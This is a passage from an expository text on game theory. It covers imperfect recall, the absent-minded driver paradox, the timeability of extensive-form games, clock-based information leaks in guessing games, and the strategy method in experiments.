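The same habit appeared on a map with payoffs of 50, 10 and 30, where the best plan is always to exit and there is no paradox. The average probability of continuing was 2% at the planning stage but 23% at the action stage. Continuing makes sense on this map only for someone already at the second intersection. If people picture themselves there, they will continue too often on this map and exit too often on the driver's map. Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation predicts the extra exits on the driver's map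 but not the extra continuing on this one.

The experiment therefore gives good evidence that people depart from their plans when they cannot bind themselves, but weaker evidence that they do so for the reason Piccione and Rubinstein gave. It cannot settle their dispute with Aumann and colleagues, which is about how a rational driver should reason.

### An organisation as the player

In Isbell's 1957 article, Piccione and Rubinstein found an interpretation of imperfect recall in which nobody has to forget anything. The "player" is an organisation whose members share the same interests and act at different times. The members may be unable to communicate, or the organisation may need to keep their instructions simple. The strategy is the full set of instructions.

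A delivery firm could guide a van by radio, with one clerk taking the call from the first intersection and another taking the call from the second if the van gets that far. Neither clerk knows which call she is taking, and both have instructions to say "continue" with probability 2/3.

The firm has the same game tree, payoffs and strategies as the driver, so this instruction is also best for the firm. The firm must hide the time from its clerks, because a clock would help them just as a watch would help the driver.

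But no clerk faces the same decision twice, and a clerk who reconsiders the plan can change only her own answer. Aumann and colleagues had to argue that the driver controls only one intersection at a time, but a clerk clearly does. Getting a call also gives her new information, as it does for Gilboa's agents. Isbell's reading is a good way to make the game playable and to find the best plan, but it removes the person who plans at the bar and then reconsiders on the road.

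The firm also differs from Huck and Müller's pairs, who chose for themselves, because it gives all its clerks one instruction.

### Wiping a program's memory

A computer program can come closer to the driver's position, because its operator can erase what it remembers. Jakobsen and colleagues give the example of comparing two poker programs. Researchers can have them play a series of hands, wipe their memories, and then replay the same hands with the roles reversed. Each program plays both sides of every deal, so luck matters less.

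In Kuhn poker, for example, program A might bet with the King and win $1 when program B folds the Queen. In the replay, B bets with the King, A calls with the Queen, and B wins $2. A loses $1 overall because it called where B had folded.

Human players would remember the hands, so organisers of matches between people and a program have generally used two people, who sit in separate rooms and each play against a copy of the program. Both rooms get the same hands, but the person and the program swap roles from one room to the other. As in Isbell's organisation, two people stand in for one player who forgets. Unlike the copies of the program, the two people may differ in how well they play poker.

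The replay makes a program forget, but it does not necessarily make the program absent-minded. When the first hand is dealt again, the program holds the cards its opponent had before, so it faces a different decision. To put the program in the driver's position, an operator would have to restore it to the same starting state at each intersection.

The operator would also have to keep the program away from the computer's clock, or it would be like the driver with a watch. The program would also need new random numbers each time. If restoring it also reset its random number generator, it would draw the same number at both intersections and do the same thing at both. In effect it would be using a mixed strategy, which never gets the driver home. If it was set to continue with probability 2/3, its average payoff would be 2/3 instead of 4/3.

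## A game with perfect recall that players with clocks cannot play

A clock can also make a game impossible to play even when nobody has to forget anything. Jakobsen and colleagues illustrate this with a guessing game in which two players each move only once.

### Guessing who goes first

An organiser tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks Player 1 to guess whether she is the first or the second person to play, and then asks Player 2 the same question. If it lands tails, he asks Player 2 first. A correct guess earns 1 and a wrong guess earns nothing. Neither player learns how the coin landed or what the other guessed.

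The tree has a chance node at the top, six decision nodes and eight endings. On the heads side, Player 1 has one node, directly below the coin toss. On the tails side she has two, one for each guess that Player 2 might already have made. These three nodes form one information set. Player 2 has one node on the tails side, directly below the coin toss, and two on the heads side, and these form another information set.

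Each player has only one information set and reaches it once. She has no earlier moves to forget, so her experience is the same at every node in the set. The game therefore has perfect recall.

Nobody can do better than chance in this game. If Player 1 answers "first" with probability a, she is right with probability a after heads and 1 − a after tails. Her expected payoff is

1/2 × a + 1/2 × (1 − a) = 1/2,

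whatever a is and whatever Player 2 does. The same holds for Player 2, so over 100 rounds the organiser should expect to pay out about 100 in total.

Suppose that he tosses the coin at minute 0, goes to one player at minute 1 and goes to the other at minute 2. A player who knows this schedule and has a watch can work out the answer from the time. Both players win every time, and the organiser pays out 200. No strategy in the original tree earns more than 1/2 on average, so the players with watches have played a different game.

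Two people with no sense of time could play the original game on this very schedule, as long as they sat in separate rooms.

### Looking for a better schedule

The organiser can try to hide the order by waiting. For example, he might always go to Player 2 at minute 2. After heads, he goes to Player 1 at minute 1, but after tails he cannot reach her before minute 3. Player 2 then cannot work out the order from her watch, but Player 1 can. If he instead hides the order from Player 1 in the same way, Player 2 can work it out.

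| Schedule | Times after heads | Times after tails | Expected payoff, Player 1 | Expected payoff, Player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One move a minute | Player 1 at 1, Player 2 at 2 | Player 2 at 1, Player 1 at 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Player 2 always at minute 2 | Player 1 at 1, Player 2 at 2 | Player 2 at 2, Player 1 at 3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Player 1 always at minute 2 | Player 1 at 2, Player 2 at 3 | Player 2 at 1, Player 1 at 2 | 1/2 | 1 |

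To show that no schedule protects both players, we first define a deterministic timing, which gives every node in the tree a time that is at least zero and at least one unit later than the time of the node before it. The timing is exact if all the nodes in each information set have the same time. The unit may be an hour or a millisecond. Times may include fractions of a unit, but the organiser can always round them down to whole numbers, because times at least one unit apart stay at least one unit apart and equal times stay equal.

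Suppose the guessing game had an exact timing, with time t₁ for all of Player 1's nodes and t₂ for all of Player 2's. After heads, Player 2 moves later than Player 1, so t₂ ≥ t₁ + 1. After tails, Player 1 moves later than Player 2, so t₁ ≥ t₂ + 1. Together these give t₁ ≥ t₁ + 2, which is impossible.

The organiser cannot escape this argument by drawing his schedule at random. If the players are to learn nothing from their watches, the time at which he comes to Player 1 must have the same probability distribution at every node in her information set, and likewise for Player 2. Let m₁ and m₂ be the averages of these two distributions. After heads, he always reaches Player 2 at least one unit after Player 1, so m₂ ≥ m₁ + 1. After tails, the order is reversed, so m₁ ≥ m₂ + 1, which contradicts the first inequality.

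Jakobsen and colleagues use averages in the same way to prove that any game with an exact random timing also has an exact deterministic one. They give each node its average time under the random timing. Each node comes at least one unit after its parent in every draw, so it also does on average. Nodes in the same information set have the same distribution of times and so the same average. The averages are therefore an exact deterministic timing.

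This proof requires the averages to be finite, but some random times have an infinite average, such as a time that equals 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Using medians instead of averages avoids this problem. The median for a node is the earliest time by which the organiser has arrived with probability at least 1/2. Every distribution has such a time, and a delay of at least one unit always makes it at least one unit later.

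A player may also remember when she made her earlier moves, so in an exact random timing the whole list of her times so far must not help her tell apart the nodes in her information set. With perfect recall, an exact deterministic timing always meets this condition, because her earlier information sets are the same at every node in her present set and each has a fixed time. Random schedules are still useful in the guessing game, because an organiser with enough time can use them to make the players' advantage as small as he likes.

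### A test for any game

The argument about t₁ and t₂ works because each player's information set leads to the other's. To look for the same problem in a larger game, we can draw one point for each information set and one for each chance node. We draw an arrow from one point to another whenever a move leads directly from a node at the first to a node at the second. We can omit the endings, since no arrows leave them. A directed cycle is a route along the arrows that returns to its starting point.

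Jakobsen and colleagues proved that a game is exactly timeable (has an exact timing) if and only if this merged graph has no directed cycle. The economist Jörgen Weibull had already defined the same class in lecture notes, in terms of a chronological order.

The guessing game has three points, one for the coin and one for each player. Arrows lead from the coin to both players. Heads adds an arrow from Player 1 to Player 2, and tails adds one from Player 2 to Player 1, so these two arrows form a cycle.

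One half of the proof extends the earlier calculation. In an exact timing, every point of the merged graph has a single time, and the time increases by at least one unit along each arrow. The graph therefore has no cycles, because a point on a cycle would have to be later than itself.

For the other half, suppose the graph has no cycle. Some point must then have no incoming arrows. If every point had an incoming arrow, you could keep walking backwards along the arrows, and with finitely many points you would eventually return to one you had visited, completing a cycle. You can give the point with no incoming arrows the time 0, then remove it and its outgoing arrows. The remaining graph has no cycle either, so you can find another such point, give it the time 1, and continue until no points are left. Every arrow then leads from an earlier time to a later one, so giving each node the time of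 its information set produces an exact timing.

The theorem includes a third, equivalent condition, which may be easier to use on a small tree. The game is exactly timeable if it can be drawn so that every node is lower on the page than its parent, and two nodes are at the same height exactly when they belong to the same information set. We can make such a drawing from an exact timing in whole numbers by first placing each node as many units down the page as its time. Different sets may then be at the same height. To separate them, we number the sets from 1 to q and move the nodes of set k up by k/q units. Any two shifts differ by less than one unit, so every node stays below its parent.

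A computer can build the merged graph and search it for cycles in linear time, so doubling the size of the tree roughly doubles the work. This makes exact timing much easier to check than many questions about forgetful players.

In Kuhn poker, the merged graph has 13 points, one for the deal and one for each of the 12 information sets. Three arrows lead from the deal to Player 1's opening sets. Each opening set leads to four of Player 2's sets, because Player 2 may hold either of the other two cards and Player 1 may check or bet. Each of Player 2's three sets after a check leads to two of the sets in which Player 1 responds to a bet. All 21 arrows lead from an earlier stage of the hand to a later one, so there is no cycle.

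Comparing players two at a time isn't enough to show whether a game has an exact timing. Suppose an organiser picks one of three pairs at random, either Ann followed by Bob, Bob followed by Carol, or Carol followed by Ann. He asks each member of the pair, in that order, to guess whether they are first or second, without telling them who the other person is. No two people ever play in both orders. But Ann's information set leads to Bob's, Bob's leads to Carol's and Carol's leads back to Ann's, so an exact timing would have to put Ann at least three units later than herself. The organiser can keep any two of the three from working out their position from the clock, for instance by always visiting Bob at minute 2 and Carol at minute 3. Ann must then play at minute 1 when paired with Bob and at minute 4 or later when paired with Carol, so she can tell from the clock whether she is first or second.

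The theorem applies to finite trees. *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (2019) gives an example of a game that can fail without a cycle. In it, a player may eat cookies for as long as she keeps rolling sixes. If her opponent moves next without knowing how many she has eaten, his single information set must have a time later than the end of every possible run of sixes, and no such time exists. This failure depends on the minimum gap between moves. If the gaps could shrink, the first cookie could take half a minute, the second a quarter, and so on, and the opponent could always move at minute 1. Shrinking gaps would not help in the guessing game, where each player would still have to move before the other.

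### Waiting for a move that does not happen

Jakobsen and colleagues also describe a variant of the guessing game in which Player 1 plays only if the coin lands heads, and then always goes first. Player 2 plays in either case and does not know whether Player 1 has already moved.

With one move a minute, Player 2 would again know whether she was first, because she would play at minute 2 after heads and at minute 1 after tails. But the merged graph now has arrows only from the coin to each player and from Player 1 to Player 2. Without an arrow back to Player 1, there is no cycle, and the method in the proof gives the coin time 0, Player 1 time 1 and Player 2 time 2. After tails, the organiser waits until minute 2 to go to Player 2. Her watch shows the same time in both cases, and her expected payoff is 1/2, as in the tree.

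Carminati and colleagues use the word "timeable" more narrowly. They require all the nodes in an information set to have the same depth, so that players always know how many moves have been made. The heads-only variant does not meet this condition, because Player 2's nodes are one step below the coin toss after tails and two steps below it after heads.

The difference between the definitions is easy to remove by adding dummy nodes, which are points in the tree where nothing is decided, such as a chance node with only one branch. Zhang and Sandholm (2022) point out in *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games* that if the information sets have a consistent order, adding dummy nodes makes the game timeable in the narrow sense. In the heads-only variant, a single dummy node after tails, representing the minute in which the organiser does nothing, puts all of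 Player 2's nodes at the same depth.

The same method works for every finite game with an exact timing. It rounds the times down to whole numbers, then adds a dummy node for each number skipped between a node and its parent. According to *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making*, the size of the tree grows at most quadratically, so a tree ten times as large may need up to about a hundred times as many added nodes.

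Dummy nodes do not help in the original guessing game. The organiser can add as many as he likes between the two players' moves, but Player 1's information set still comes first after heads, and Player 2's comes first after tails.

### Recall and timing are separate conditions

A game may satisfy either condition without the other, as these examples show.

| | Exactly timeable | Not exactly timeable |
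|---|---|---|
| **Perfect recall** | Kuhn poker, Texas Hold'em | The coin-guessing game |
| **Imperfect recall** | The left-right game | The absent-minded driver |

The left-right game has the same structure as an example in which Piccione and Rubinstein let a player forget her own first move. Its merged graph has two points and one arrow, from her first decision to her second, so an organiser can schedule the decisions at minutes 1 and 2. If she looks at her watch at minute 2, she learns only that this is her second decision, which she already knows from her information set. She must not know whether she went left or right, and the time is the same in both cases. Passing the cycle test shows only that the schedule need not reveal anything. An ordinary person still can't play this game, because she will remember which way she went.

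In the guessing game, the organiser can rely on the players' memories but cannot find a schedule. This can happen only with at least two players. In a single-player game with perfect recall, the player has made the same number of earlier moves at every node in each of her information sets. That number increases each time she moves, so no route along the arrows can bring her back to an earlier set. Chance nodes cannot close a cycle by themselves, since each is a separate point in the tree. With two players, each can have a consistent order of her own moves even though the two orders cannot be combined into one schedule.

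The driver's merged graph has just one point, because both intersections belong to the same information set. The road from the first intersection to the second becomes an arrow from that point to itself, so an exact timing would need a time t with t ≥ t + 1, which is impossible. Absent-mindedness always rules out an exact timing, because some path visits an information set and later returns to it, which creates a cycle in the merged graph. Moves by other players or chance between the two visits only make the cycle longer.

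A forgetful player can also cause a cycle without being absent-minded. Suppose a person visits a red room and a blue room, in an order decided by a coin toss. In each room she guesses whether it is her first, and by the time she enters the second she has forgotten the other. She never meets the same information set twice, because she can see the colour of the walls. But red leads to blue after heads and blue leads to red after tails, so the two information sets form a cycle, and a watch would tell her whether she was in her first room.

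The cycle test also reveals a difficulty with Gilboa's treatment of the driver. His *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* argues that decision problems can and should be set up so that no path meets an information set more than once. This removes arrows from a point to itself but allows longer cycles. His own two-agent version has such a cycle because either agent may go first, so each agent's information set leads to the other's.

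Gilboa's agents have perfect recall, but they could not play this game if they had watches and an organiser called them in the order of the intersections. For example, if he called them at minutes 1 and 2, they would get home every time, like the driver with a watch.

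## Hiding the order of moves with random times

The guessing game has no exact timing, so players with watches always have some advantage. But the organiser can make this advantage very small by starting at a random time.

### A random start

Suppose he secretly picks a whole number i from 1 to 100, with equal probabilities. He goes to the first player at minute i and to the second at minute i + 1. The players know this method but not the number.

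If he comes to a player at minute 1, she must be first, and if he comes at minute 101, she must be second. At any other minute, she is equally likely to be first or second, and her watch doesn't help her tell which. For example, he might come at minute 40 because she is first and i = 40, or because she is second and i = 39.

Minutes 1 and 101 each have probability 1/200 for her, so she knows the answer 1% of the time and otherwise has to guess. Her expected payoff is

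0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 1/2 = 0.505,

compared with 0.5 for a player without a watch. Over 100 rounds, the organiser should expect to pay out 101 in total. On the fixed schedule of one move a minute, he paid 200.

Total variation distance measures how much a player's time reveals about whether she is first or second. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Her time is equally likely to be any minute from 1 to 100 if she is first, and any minute from 2 to 101 if she is second. The event "minute 1" has probability 1/100 in the first case and 0 in the second, and no event has a larger difference, so the distance is 1/100. More generally, if the last possible minute is N, the distance is 1/(N − 1). The organiser can make it as small as he likes by allowing more time.

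The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical, and 1 when a single observation always shows which of them it came from. Jakobsen (2015) proved in *A numbers-on-foreheads game* that the distance equals a gambler's average gain, in dollars, when he uses the best strategy in the following bet. A fair coin selects one of the two distributions, and the gambler sees one number drawn from it. He wins $1 if he names the right distribution and loses $1 if he names the wrong one. For the times above, his average gain is 1 cent.

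Jakobsen and colleagues extend this to other games by defining a random timing as a random choice among complete schedules, each giving every node a time. A player's timing information at a node is the list of times of her moves so far, including the current one. A random timing is an ε-timing if, for any two nodes in the same information set, the distributions of this list are at most ε apart. The organiser's schedule is therefore a 0.01-timing. A game is approximately timeable if it has an ε-timing for every ε above zero.

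No schedule that fits between minutes 1 and 101 can do better. For at least one player, the average time must be at least a minute later when she moves second than when she moves first. If the distributions of her time in the two cases are a distance ε apart, their averages differ by at most ε times the width of the range, which is 100 minutes here, so ε must be at least 0.01.

*Guess the Larger Number* (2016) describes a close relative of this game. Bob writes down two different numbers, and Alice sees one of them at random and has to say whether it is the larger. Whatever he writes, she can do better than chance by picking a random threshold and answering "larger" if the number she sees is above it. If the threshold falls between Bob's two numbers, she is always right, and otherwise she is right half the time.

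Players with watches can use the same trick, answering "second" if the time is later than a random threshold. If they choose the threshold uniformly at random between minutes 1 and 101, it falls between the organiser's two times with probability 1/100. Each player is then right 50.5% of the time, the most she can achieve. If the threshold can fall at any time, the two players together do better than chance against any random schedule, so Bob and the organiser can bring the odds close to even but not exactly even.

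### What the clock is worth

A small distance also limits how much a watch can help in other games. Suppose that all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, that a player moves only once, and that the other players ignore the clock. Without a watch, she can imitate any strategy that depends on the time. She chooses one node in her information set, draws a random time from the distribution of times at that node, and does what the strategy prescribes for that time.

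If she is at that node, the imitation does as well as the original. If she is at another node in the set, the distribution of real times there is within ε of the one she used, so her expected payoff is at most ε lower. The watch therefore raises her expected payoff by at most ε. In the guessing game with ε = 0.01, it raises it by 0.005.

Therefore, if the players' strategies form an equilibrium in the original tree, a player who moves once can gain at most ε by using a watch while the others keep to their strategies.

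Jakobsen and colleagues point out that this argument applies to any leaked information, not only time, if its distributions differ by at most ε within an information set. In Kuhn poker, for example, Player 2 might learn something about his opponent's card from the referee's voice. He moves once a hand, and the payoffs run from −$2 to $2, a range of 4 instead of 1. If ε is 0.01, listening to the voice can earn him at most an extra 4 cents a hand.

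A player who moves several times has more chances to profit from a leak. Jakobsen and colleagues state that if she has at most m moves in any play of the game, she can gain at most mε from the clock. They also show that her gain can come close to this bound.

In their example, a player has up to m rounds to guess a number. In each round, chance picks a number and she can guess it or pass. A correct guess earns 1, a wrong one earns nothing, and either ends the game. If she passes, she learns the number and a new round begins, but in the last round she has to guess. With ten rounds and numbers from 1 to 100, she wins with probability 0.01 whatever she does. Suppose that in each round the organiser has a 1% chance of coming late, by as many minutes as the number. She can pass until he is late and then read the number off her watch. He is late at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^10, or about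 0.096, so the watch raises her chance of winning by about 0.095, to about 0.105. This gain is just under mε = 0.1.

However, the mε bound fails in some games where a player moves more than once. Suppose the organiser tosses a coin and hides it. A player first picks one of 100 numbered doors and then says how the coin landed. She gets a payoff of 1 if she is right. Without a watch, she is right half the time. At a random minute from 1 to 100, the organiser asks her to pick a door. He normally comes back for her answer at minute 101. But if the coin landed tails and the number on her door equals the minute at which she picked it, he comes back at minute 102.

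For any particular door, heads and tails lead to different times only if the first minute matches the door, which has probability 1/100, so this is a 0.01-timing. With two moves, the mε bound would limit the value of a watch to 0.02. But a player with a watch sees the minute before she picks a door. She can pick the matching door every time and learn how the coin landed from when the organiser returns, so she always wins, and the watch is worth 0.5.

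In their proof, Jakobsen and colleagues go through the player's moves one at a time and allow a loss of ε for each. They assume the times at her second move have their usual distribution, but this is no longer true once she has used an early time to decide where to go. In any one game, the value of a watch still falls to zero as ε does, because she can steer towards only a limited number of places in the tree. But the organiser may need a much smaller ε than the mε bound suggests.

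The other players must also ignore the clock. Suppose one of them goes left at even minutes and right at odd ones, and the next player, who wants to match that choice, moves exactly a minute later. With a watch, she can match it every time, even if the first player moves at a random minute and she can't tell from the time of her own move where she is in the tree.

### Schedules for longer games

For any game with perfect recall, an organiser can draw a random list of increasing times and schedule the first move after the top of the tree at the first time on the list, the next move at the second time, and so on, whichever branch the players follow. Each player sees only the times of her own moves. Because she has perfect recall, she has made the same number of earlier moves at every node in any one of her information sets, so she sees the same number of times at each of those nodes. She must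 not be able to tell from those times which places in the list they came from.

The organiser therefore needs a list in which any two selections of the same size look almost alike. Jakobsen studied such lists using a gambling game. A dealer sticks a number on each gambler's forehead, and each gambler can see every number except his own. He then names two ranks, such as "lowest" and "highest". If his number has the first rank, the dealer pays him $1, and if it has the second, he pays the dealer $1.

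With two gamblers, the dealer can use the numbers i and i + 1, with i random from 1 to 100. A gambler knows his own rank if he sees 1 or 101, so he gains 1 cent a game on average. Jakobsen proved that the dealer cannot avoid an expected loss, but can make it as small as she likes with any number of gamblers.

Consecutive numbers do not work for three gamblers, because someone who sees 40 and 42 knows that he has 41. The dealer has to disguise the gap as well. In Jakobsen's solution, the dealer picks a random starting number and a random K, say from 1 to 10, and makes each number 2^K larger than the one before. With K = 3, the numbers might be 500, 508 and 516.

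The gambler with 508 sees 500 and 516, a gap of 16. He would see the same gap if K were 4 and his number were the lowest or the highest, because leaving out the middle number doubles the gap, as does raising K by one. The random K therefore hides who has the middle number, just as the random start hid the order of two players. A gambler can tell whether he has the middle number only when the gap is the smallest or largest possible. If it is 2, he does not have the middle number, and if it is 2,048, he does.

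The starting number must also come from a long range, so that the lower two numbers look like the upper two. If the dealer picks it between 1 and 2,048, the distance between any two of the pairs that a gambler might see is at most 0.2, and the dealer never needs a number above 4,096. If the dealer instead picks K from 1 to 100 and lengthens the starting range to match, the distance falls to at most 0.02, but the highest number rises to 2^102. An organiser who used these numbers as minutes might have to wait about 10^25 years.

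Jakobsen builds longer lists step by step from shorter ones. Suppose X₁, X₂ and X₃ are a good list for three moves, and the three values are usually well apart. The list for four moves starts at a random time from a very long range. The gaps after the first, second and third moves are random numbers from 1 to about 2^X₁, 2^X₂ and 2^X₃, respectively. Each gap usually comes from a far longer range than the one before.

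A player who misses one of the middle moves sees two neighbouring gaps added together. The smaller gap barely changes the distribution of the sum. For example, adding a random number from 1 to 1,000 to a random number from 1 to 1,000,000 changes the distribution by a distance of only about 0.0005. So she sees roughly the list of gaps with the smaller one left out. That is almost the same as leaving out one of the three X values, and the old list already hides which of those is missing. If she misses the first move, the first gap is added to the long random start and barely changes its distribution either.

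Each extra move makes the required times exponential in the previous ones. The table shows how the largest time in the list must grow as ε shrinks. The constant c can differ between rows, and between the best known schedule and the proven minimum.

| Times in the list | What a player who misses one of them can study | Largest time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The size of a single time | about 1/ε |
| 3 | The gap between two times | 2^(c/ε) |
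| 4 | The ratio of two gaps | 2^(2^(c/ε)) |

The dealer can halve her expected loss by roughly doubling her highest number when there are two gamblers, but with three she has to roughly square it.

*Online Ordinal Problems* (2022) uses gaps of very different sizes in a similar game, where the player guesses the rank of a missing number. It finds that enormous numbers are unavoidable in general, but if the player only has to guess whether a number is the largest, a range of order (n/ε)^n is enough for n numbers. This suggests that an organiser could need much less time in a game where he has less to hide.

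### Why this does not help the driver

Jakobsen and colleagues state that all games are approximately timeable, but their proof assumes that a player has made the same number of earlier moves at every node in an information set. Perfect recall guarantees this, but the absent-minded driver lacks perfect recall. His timing information is one time at the first intersection and a list of two times at the second. These are never equal, so the distance is 1 on every schedule, and no ε-timing exists for any ε below 1.

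The guessing game and the driver's game both fail the cycle test. With random times, the organiser of the guessing game can reduce a player's advantage to half a percentage point in under two hours, but no amount of waiting helps in the driver's game. Carminati and colleagues also note that absent-mindedness creates difficulties beyond the lack of a timing.

A forgetful player can rule out an approximation even without absent-mindedness. The person who visits a red room and a blue room in random order has made no earlier move if she sees the red room first, and one if she sees it second. Her lists again have different lengths, so the distance is 1.

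In these examples, the players remember the times of their earlier moves but not the moves themselves. Suppose instead that the driver forgets the times too, and sees only the current time on his watch. The organiser brings him to the first intersection at a random minute from 1 to 100 and to the second a minute later. The distributions of the times at the two intersections are then only 0.01 apart. But the driver can plan to continue at odd minutes and exit at even ones. With probability 1/2, he reaches the first intersection at an odd minute, continues, exits at the second and gets home. Otherwise he takes the first exit. His expected payoff is 2, compared with 4/3 for his best plan without a watch.

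Comparing the times at one intersection with those at the other doesn't reveal this, because the driver profits from the fixed gap between the two times. The organiser would also have to vary the gap.

### How long the players must wait

Some games require long waits whatever method is used, as Jakobsen and colleagues show with a three-player game. Chance secretly gives the players the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and they move in the order 2-3-3-1-1-2. The players have no real choices to make. The organiser only has to prevent them from working out their numbers from the times of their moves.

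Let a be the wait between the two moves of the player with number 3, b the wait for number 1, and c the wait for number 2. Both of the shorter waits fall inside the longer one, so c is greater than a + b. The sum a + b is at least 2√(ab), so, taking logarithms to base 2,

log c ≥ 1 + (log a + log b)/2.

So the average of log c must be at least 1 higher than the average of log a or the average of log b. If no run of the game lasts longer than 2^L units, all three logarithms lie between 0 and L, because every wait is at least one unit. A distance of ε can change an average over this range by at most εL, so εL must be at least 1. Some run must therefore last at least 2^(1/ε) units.

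Jakobsen and colleagues state a weaker bound of 2^(1/(2ε)), because they need some slack for a later proof. Even this bound requires 32 units at ε = 0.1 and 2^50 units at ε = 0.01. If a unit is one second, 2^50 units is about 36 million years. The bound without slack requires 1,024 units and 2^100 units. Even for computers that need only a nanosecond per move, 2^100 units would be about 40 trillion years.

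The long runs cannot be rare either. Suppose the organiser has a 0.01-timing in which at most 1% of runs exceed some limit. He could discard those runs and draw again. A formula from Jakobsen and colleagues for the effect of ignoring rare events bounds the new distance by (0.01 + 0.01)/0.99, or about 0.02. But a timing with that distance still needs a run of at least 2^49 seconds. So in any 0.01-timing of this game, more than 1% of runs must last longer than 2^49 seconds, or nearly 18 million years.

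For this game, a single exponential is also enough. The organiser can leave one unit between moves by different players and give numbers 1 and 3 the same wait, picked at random from the sequence 1, 5, 13, 29 and so on, in which each term is twice the previous one plus 3. The wait for number 2 is then the next term in the sequence, so it looks like an ordinary wait from another run. With a long enough random start, the players can learn very little from the times. The general method for six moves would need four 2s stacked in the exponent, so it can be extremely wasteful.

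Other games do need such stacks, called power towers. For any height r, Jakobsen and colleagues construct a game with 16r + 3 players, each of whom moves at most 3r times. If ε is small enough, every ε-timing of this game has runs at least as long as a tower of r 2s with 1/ε on top. For example, a tower of two 2s with 10 on top is 2^1,024, which has 309 digits. Similar games exist even if the organiser can make the players' clocks run fast or slow by a fixed factor.

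The case of four times shows where the second exponent comes from. Suppose a player sees the first and last times and one of the two in between. She can work out what fraction of the whole span has passed by that middle time. This fraction is larger if she has seen the third time than if she has seen the second, but its averages in the two cases can differ by at most ε. The gap between the second and third times must therefore be, on average, at most a fraction ε of the whole span.

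Jakobsen compares other sets of three times and shows that the gaps almost always grow or shrink quickly. If they grow, he takes the logarithms of the distances from the first time to each of the other three. These logarithms are at least one unit apart, and they must be as hard for the player to tell apart as the original times. They therefore form a schedule for three moves, which must reach about 2^(c/ε), so the original times must reach about 2^(2^(c/ε)). If the gaps shrink, the same argument works backwards from the last time. Each additional time in the list lets him take logarithms once more.

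For four times and ε = 1/200, his bound comes to about 10^225 units. Jakobsen compares the time required with the age of the universe, which is about 10^61 Planck times. A Planck time is about 5 × 10^−44 seconds.

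## What the impossibility assumes about clocks and the rules of play

Some games need such long waits that the organiser may prefer to drop one of the assumptions behind the impossibility. There are four:

- Players move one at a time, in the order of the tree, with at least one unit of time between moves.
- They know how the organiser schedules the moves.
- They have accurate clocks and know when the game began.
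- During play, each player knows only what her information sets contain.

Keeping the schedule secret does not help for long. Suppose the organiser of the guessing game makes one move a minute but tells nobody the schedule, so each player has to form her own beliefs about it. If both have the same beliefs, they are like players who face random timing, and at least one of them will learn something from her watch. For neither to learn anything, their beliefs must differ. Each might think, for example, that the organiser always comes to her at minute 2 and schedules the other player around her. They cannot both be right, and over many rounds they would notice which answers win at which times.

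The impossibility also assumes that the players' knowledge during play matters. Li and Wang (2015), in *From rules to runs*, distinguish the information that the rules give a player from what she knows while playing, much as Battigalli and Generoso do. If only the rules count, an organiser who says nothing about the coin has run the game correctly, even if the players own watches. But the players then earn 1 each instead of 1/2, using strategies that do not exist in the tree. Anyone who wants the tree to describe how people play has to keep this assumption.

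### Submitting strategies in advance

The organiser could collect a complete strategy from each player before he tosses the coin, and work out the result himself. Player 1 might tell him to answer "first" with probability 0.7. Her expected payoff is 1/2, as in the tree, and her watch is useless because she has nothing left to decide.

Jakobsen and colleagues reject this method because it departs from the natural meaning of the tree and would make games of imperfect recall playable too. For instance, the organiser could roll a die for the driver at each intersection, and the driver would average 4/3 without forgetting anything.

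Someone who cares only about outcomes has little reason to object that the method also works for forgetful players. If anything, it lets them coordinate choices that they could not coordinate during play. In the penalty shoot-out, for example, the striker could toss a coin and submit either "left, left" or "right, right". To prevent this, the organiser would have to require a separate random choice at each information set. He doesn't need this rule if the players have perfect recall, because by Kuhn's theorem mixed and behavioural strategies can then achieve the same outcomes.

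The argument from what the tree means is stronger, because people may submit a different strategy from the one they would follow during play. Suppose one player offers another either 10 or 25 out of 50, and both get nothing if the second refuses. If the second player cares only about money, he will accept 10 when offered it. But if he submits a strategy in advance and expects an offer of 25, he loses nothing by writing "accept only 25". If the proposer expects this, she will offer 25. In the tree, theorists usually rule out such empty threats by requiring subgame perfection, which means the strategies must form an equilibrium in every part of the game that is itself a game. When players submit whole strategies simultaneously, the game has no such smaller parts, so this requirement no longer rules out the threat.

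Chen and Schonger, in *Invariance of Equilibrium to the Strategy Method I*, describe a long-standing disagreement about whether this matters. According to them, Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens held that the list of strategies and payoffs is enough to solve a game. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten held that the solution must also depend on the order of moves.

Chen and Schonger argue that even the first view does not make the two methods equivalent, because players may care about more than money. Suppose the responder also gets satisfaction worth 5 from not having agreed to an unfair offer. If he is actually offered 10, he takes it, since 10 is more than 5. Now suppose he must decide before seeing the offer, and thinks there is a 20% chance it will be 10 and an 80% chance it will be 25. Agreeing to accept either offer is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 25 = 22. Agreeing to accept only 25 is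 worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 30 = 25, because he gets the extra 5 whichever offer comes. He therefore commits to refusing an offer of 10, which he would have accepted if he had seen it first.

Experimental economists often collect strategies in advance, so they have checked how much this changes people's choices. Brandts and Charness (2011), in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, surveyed 29 comparisons and found no difference in 16 of them, though people punished others more often when they responded directly. In *Strategy vs. direct-response method* (2026), more than 8,000 people played a prisoner's dilemma or a small bargaining game. Those who answered in advance were as likely as those who responded directly to reward cooperation and refuse unfair offers. They were less likely to reward defection or refuse fair offers, which the study interprets as fewer mistakes.

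For someone who cares only about outcomes, then, the reply is weak in the guessing game, which has no threats and gives the players nothing to resent. It is stronger in games where a player's choice depends on whether she faces a situation or only imagines it.

### Betting at the same time

A less drastic change is to toss the coin and then question both players at once. Neither player learns the other's answer in the original game, so each still has an expected payoff of 1/2. Their watches also show the same time whichever way the coin landed.

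Jakobsen and colleagues block this with a small change to the rules. The organiser now offers the second player a bet only if the first guessed correctly, so he must hear one answer before deciding whether to ask for the other. If both players always answer "first", each is right half the time, and neither can do better by changing her answer. With watches and one move a minute, both can again win every time.

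The organiser could still question both players at once and ignore the second player's answer if the first player's was wrong, and the payoffs would match those in the tree. But the second player would be answering a question that she might never face in the tree, so this is advance submission on a smaller scale. Anyone who accepts advance submission has no reason to reject this version of it.

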